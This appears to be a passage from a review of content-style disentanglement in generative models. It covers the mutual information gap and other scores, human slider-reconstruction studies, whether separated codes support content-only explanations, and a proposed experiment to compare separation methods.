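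A program can replace human inspection of the decoded examples. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) describes a procedure that swaps some of the numbers in a code between two examples, decodes the result, and uses a pretrained classifier to detect which property changed. Repeating this many times shows which numbers control which property. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (2026) describes a model that divides a code for a person's skill into parts, one for each subskill, and scores how far a swap's effects are concentrated in the features it was meant to change. The score fell substantially when the model was not trained on such swaps, and a rival model trained on direct measurements of the subskills also did worse. Selective control therefore seems to need its own training signal, although a model trained on swaps has an advantage in a test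 that uses them.

Human ratings can miss information that leaks into a representation. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how "disentangled" an edited image was from the original. They saw only the images, so they could not have noticed leaked information that the decoder ignored.

### Scoring the codes

Where researchers know the true factors behind each image, they can score the codes directly. One widely used score is the mutual information gap. For each factor v, it takes the number in the code that holds the most information about v, subtracts the information held by the runner-up, and divides by the entropy of v:

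gap(v) = ( I(z₁;v) − I(z₂;v) ) / H(v)

Here z₁ is the best number for that factor and z₂ the second best. The score is the average gap over all factors and ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose each image shows one of four equally common shapes (2 bits) in one of two equally common colours (1 bit), and shape and colour are independent.

| What the numbers in the code hold | Gap for shape | Gap for colour | Score |
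|---|---|---|---|
| a: shape; b: colour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a: shape; b: colour and 1 bit about the shape | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| a: shape and colour; b: nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a: shape; b: colour; c: colour again | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the second row, b also carries half of the information about shape, so the gap for shape is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The third row gets a perfect score even though one number mixes all the factors. The fourth row loses half its score because of a harmless copy. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) explains that such scores mainly measure compactness, meaning whether each factor is stored in a single number. It adds that researchers don't agree on how to define or measure disentanglement.

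*Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025) describes another score, which detects the mixture in the third row. It depends on how many factors each number helps to predict, and is 0 for a number that is equally important for all of them. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) reports both scores and a third. For content and style codes with hundreds of numbers each, it makes more sense to treat each code as one unit, since copies within a code do no harm.

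*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) found that the mutual information gap needs roughly 500 or more examples to be reliable, and that it can change with the direction of a correlation between the factors.

### Rebuilding images with sliders

None of these scores uses human participants. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct test of whether people can tell what a code represents. Participants saw an image, a target image and a slider for each number in the code. They moved the sliders until the decoder's output matched the target closely enough, and could skip a target after 30 or 45 seconds. The reasoning is that people who understand the sliders will know which one to move and in which direction.

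The first experiment used simple shapes and curves with five known factors. It compared an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder, and a model whose sliders controlled the true factors. Fifteen online workers tried all three models on each kind of data.

| Data | Model | Mutual information gap | Targets matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Autoencoder | 0.03 | 15% |
| Shapes | Variational autoencoder | 0.09 | 51% |
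| Shapes | True factors | 1.00 | 75% |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 0.03 | 34% |
| Curves | Variational autoencoder | 0.15 | 63% |
| Curves | True factors | 1.00 | 83% |

The score ranks the models correctly, but the size of an increase is a poor guide to how many more targets are matched. On the shapes, the share of matched targets rose by 36 percentage points when the score rose by 0.06, but by only 24 points when the score rose by a further 0.91.

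Other workers answered questions about static pictures, such as whether a hidden slider was set to low, medium or high. The results didn't clearly distinguish the models. On the curves, when each level was illustrated by a group of example images, people answered correctly more often for the entangled autoencoder (81%) than for the true factors (65%). Participants who thought aloud said they just matched pictures. This is another reason to distrust printed rows of images as evidence that people understand a model.

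The second experiment used MNIST digits and relates more directly to content and style. One model learned from digit labels, so users could pick the digit with a button and adjust the handwriting with five sliders. A different group of 15 workers used each model.

| Model | Targets matched | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 |
| Variational autoencoder | 40% | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN (adversarial, no labels) | 51% | 5.7 |
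| Variational autoencoder with independence penalty | 62% | 5.0 |
| The same with a separate digit code | 73% | 3.4 |

The groups are small. Between the first and last rows, only the difference in a third measure, the error accumulated while people worked, passes the strict threshold that Ross and colleagues set for their 435 statistical tests. The 11-point gain from adding the digit code is only about 1.2 standard errors, and the drop in difficulty is about three. The true differences may be larger, because the analysis left out people who matched no target. With ten sliders, that and other exclusions removed 58% of the autoencoder's users and 12% of the users of the model with a digit code.

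Ten students also thought aloud and labelled the sliders. When the model had only the independence penalty, they gave labels such as "3-5-6" and "6-7", because moving a slider changed the digit. When the model had a separate digit code, they mostly wrote labels such as "rotate" and "thickness", and often agreed with each other. All ten found this model easier to understand than the autoencoder, but none claimed to understand it completely. Their average rating of how well they understood it fell from 3.6 out of 5 with five sliders to 2.4 with ten.

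Matching the target doesn't prove that a participant understood the sliders. Participants who couldn't make sense of them moved them one by one and watched the similarity score, and one said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time. Eight of the ten also complained that the score didn't match how similar the images looked. People already know what digits and handwriting are, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could discover unfamiliar factors in, say, medical data.

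### Later studies with people

Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022), in *GANSlider*, gave a similar task to 138 people, using realistic faces and between one and ten sliders. Each extra slider multiplied the odds of a better interpretability rating by 0.66, so the odds with five sliders were about a fifth of those with one. Everyone started with one slider and worked up to ten, so fatigue may explain part of this decline. Preview images along each slider reduced the number of adjustments but did not make people faster or more accurate. The paper recommends showing at most three to five sliders.

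*LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) had 15 students rebuild pictures of wild animals with two interfaces. One had eight sliders that worked the same way for every image. The other let users choose a group of similar images, then offered controls computed for that group. Students were similarly accurate with both interfaces but took longer with the second. Several said that a control became harder to interpret when it changed several features at once, as the argument for separation predicts.

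Both studies varied the interface and kept the image generator fixed. Neither they nor Ross and colleagues compared the same network with and without adversarial training to remove style from the content code. The evidence from people therefore supports separated codes in general more than it supports adversarial training.

### Explaining a prediction without the nuisance factor

The best argument that separation makes models easier to interpret is that it lets someone explain a prediction by the content alone. If the code z depends only on the content c, then z = f(c), and any prediction h(z) equals h(f(c)). Changing the lighting or the speaker would therefore change neither the code nor the prediction.

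Making a code independent of a nuisance factor doesn't guarantee that it is easier to interpret. Suppose an encoder stores A as 0 and B as 1 for women, and the reverse for men. If A and B are equally common in both groups, the code is independent of gender. But if a classifier outputs "yes" whenever the code is 0, the only correct explanation is "A and a woman, or B and a man". Independence isn't necessary either. A code for profession is correlated with gender if most nurses in the data are women, yet "the text describes work on a hospital ward" may fully explain why a classifier predicted "nurse". An explanation can leave out the nuisance factor if the code depends only on content. Training on pairs with the same content and different style encourages this directly, whereas training against an adversary that predicts the nuisance factor encourages only independence.

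If a probe finds a leak, an explanation based on content alone may therefore be wrong, though it could still be right if the classifier doesn't use the leaked information. The direct test is to change the nuisance factor in the input, keep the content fixed, and see whether the prediction changes.

The studies with sliders don't test this claim, because they used models that generate outputs rather than make predictions. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) comes closer to testing it. In its three studies, each with 21 to 23 people, participants compared concept-based explanations of images, picked the relevant concepts, and rated descriptions. But people can prefer an explanation that leaves out something the model used.

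### Does partial separation work best?

Liu, Thermos and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement*, argue that more separation isn't always better and report a "sweet spot" between the degree of separation, performance and how meaningful the content code is. They studied three systems in which the content code is a stack of image-sized maps and the style code is a list of numbers. They removed or replaced parts of each system and measured the distance correlation between the two codes, which runs from 0 to 1, with lower values meaning better separation.

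| Task and score | Distance correlation (score), from most to least separated |
|---|---|
| Finding body landmarks, higher is better | 0.25 (0.58), 0.36 (0.64), 0.65 (0.71), 0.69 (0.68), 0.76 (0.47) |
| Outlining the heart in scans, higher is better | 0.44 (0.63), 0.49 (0.62), 0.52 (0.75), 0.64 (0.61) |
| Translating street scenes, image error, lower is better | 0.40 (104.5), 0.43 (52.5), 0.44 (73.5), 0.66 (71.4) |

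Only the body landmarks show a convincing rise and fall. On the heart scans, the peak is a single version with a different decoder, while the other three score almost the same despite very different separation. By Liu and colleagues' measure, the style code also held almost no information about the scan in any version. The heart results come from training with 1.5% of the labels. With all the labels, every version scored between 0.81 and 0.83. For street scenes, the error halves between correlations of 0.40 and 0.43, so something other than separation must be responsible. The version they consider the best balance of quality and variety is the least separated of the four, not an intermediate one.

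Some versions also drop a training loss and others change the network's design, so the table doesn't show the effect of separation alone. The results still support the weaker conclusion that maximum separation is a poor target.

Liu and colleagues judged the content codes by eye, calling them interpretable if different objects or body parts appeared in different maps. Interpretability in this sense seems to depend more on constraints built into the content code than on its separation from style. The original heart system forces each pixel into one map. Removing that constraint lowered the distance correlation from 0.49 to 0.44, which means the codes were slightly better separated. But Liu and colleagues report that removing such constraints spreads the anatomy across the maps and makes them harder to interpret.

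### Tangles inside each code

Critics of the approach can object that splitting a code in two leaves the factors within each part entangled. Mathieu and colleagues concede that their model doesn't try to separate these factors and that nothing prevents "highly entangled factors of variation" within either code. Their style code for faces, toys and game characters has 512 numbers, and changing one may alter the pose, lighting and expression together. Requiring the numbers to be independent wouldn't determine which factor each one represents, as the impossibility theorem shows.

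A coarse division can still answer many people's questions. Someone who wants another digit in the same handwriting can copy the whole style code without knowing what any number in it means. Jia, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *StyleDecoupler*, use a style code in this way to search for artworks in a similar style. They take the features of a network trained on images and captions, and subtract the part that points in the same direction as a content code. On their own collection of 280,000 artworks, the top search result was right 70.3% of the time, compared with 66.8% for the original features. About half of that gain came when they added written descriptions from GPT-4o, before they added the network that supplies the content features. Ratings based on the style code differed from those of five art experts by 0.91 on average, only slightly less than the 0.97 for GPT-4o's ratings.

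A content code can also be simple enough to interpret without dividing it further. *Unsupervised Disentanglement of Content and Style via Variance-Invariance Constraints* (2024) describes a model that picks its content code from a short list of learned entries. These entries clearly matched the true digits in phone numbers and the true pitches of musical notes, but the match was not one to one for photographs of house numbers.

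The coarse reply works well for the claims about control and explanation, but less well for the claim that people can tell what a code holds. Someone who asks how two people's handwriting differs needs to look inside the style code. Even there, a coarse division seems to help, because removing the digit left sliders that people could name.

### An experiment that could settle it

The existing studies change too many things at once. A better experiment would train four versions of one network: one with no separation, one that separates content from style, one with a penalty that separates the numbers within each code, and one with both. All four would have the same number of controls and rebuild images about equally well. The images should show unfamiliar computer-generated objects, so researchers know the true factors but participants can't guess them.

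Each participant would use one version and do two tasks after some practice:

1. Given an image and a proposed slider movement, choose which of four images will result. People can't solve this by trial and error.
2. Given a prediction and its explanation in terms of content, say whether the prediction would change under different lighting. The researchers then render the object in that lighting and check.

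A separately trained classifier would score a random sample of swaps, and new probes would test each code for leakage. If separating content from style improves the first task as much as both kinds of separation together, the coarse reply is right. If only the penalty within each code helps, the critics are right. Repeating the experiment with several adversary weights would also test the claim about a sweet spot without changing the network's design.

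The groups would have to be larger than before, with about 80 people per version, to detect an 11-point difference in success rates, the size of the gain from adding a digit code. This assumes that results vary as much as they did on MNIST.
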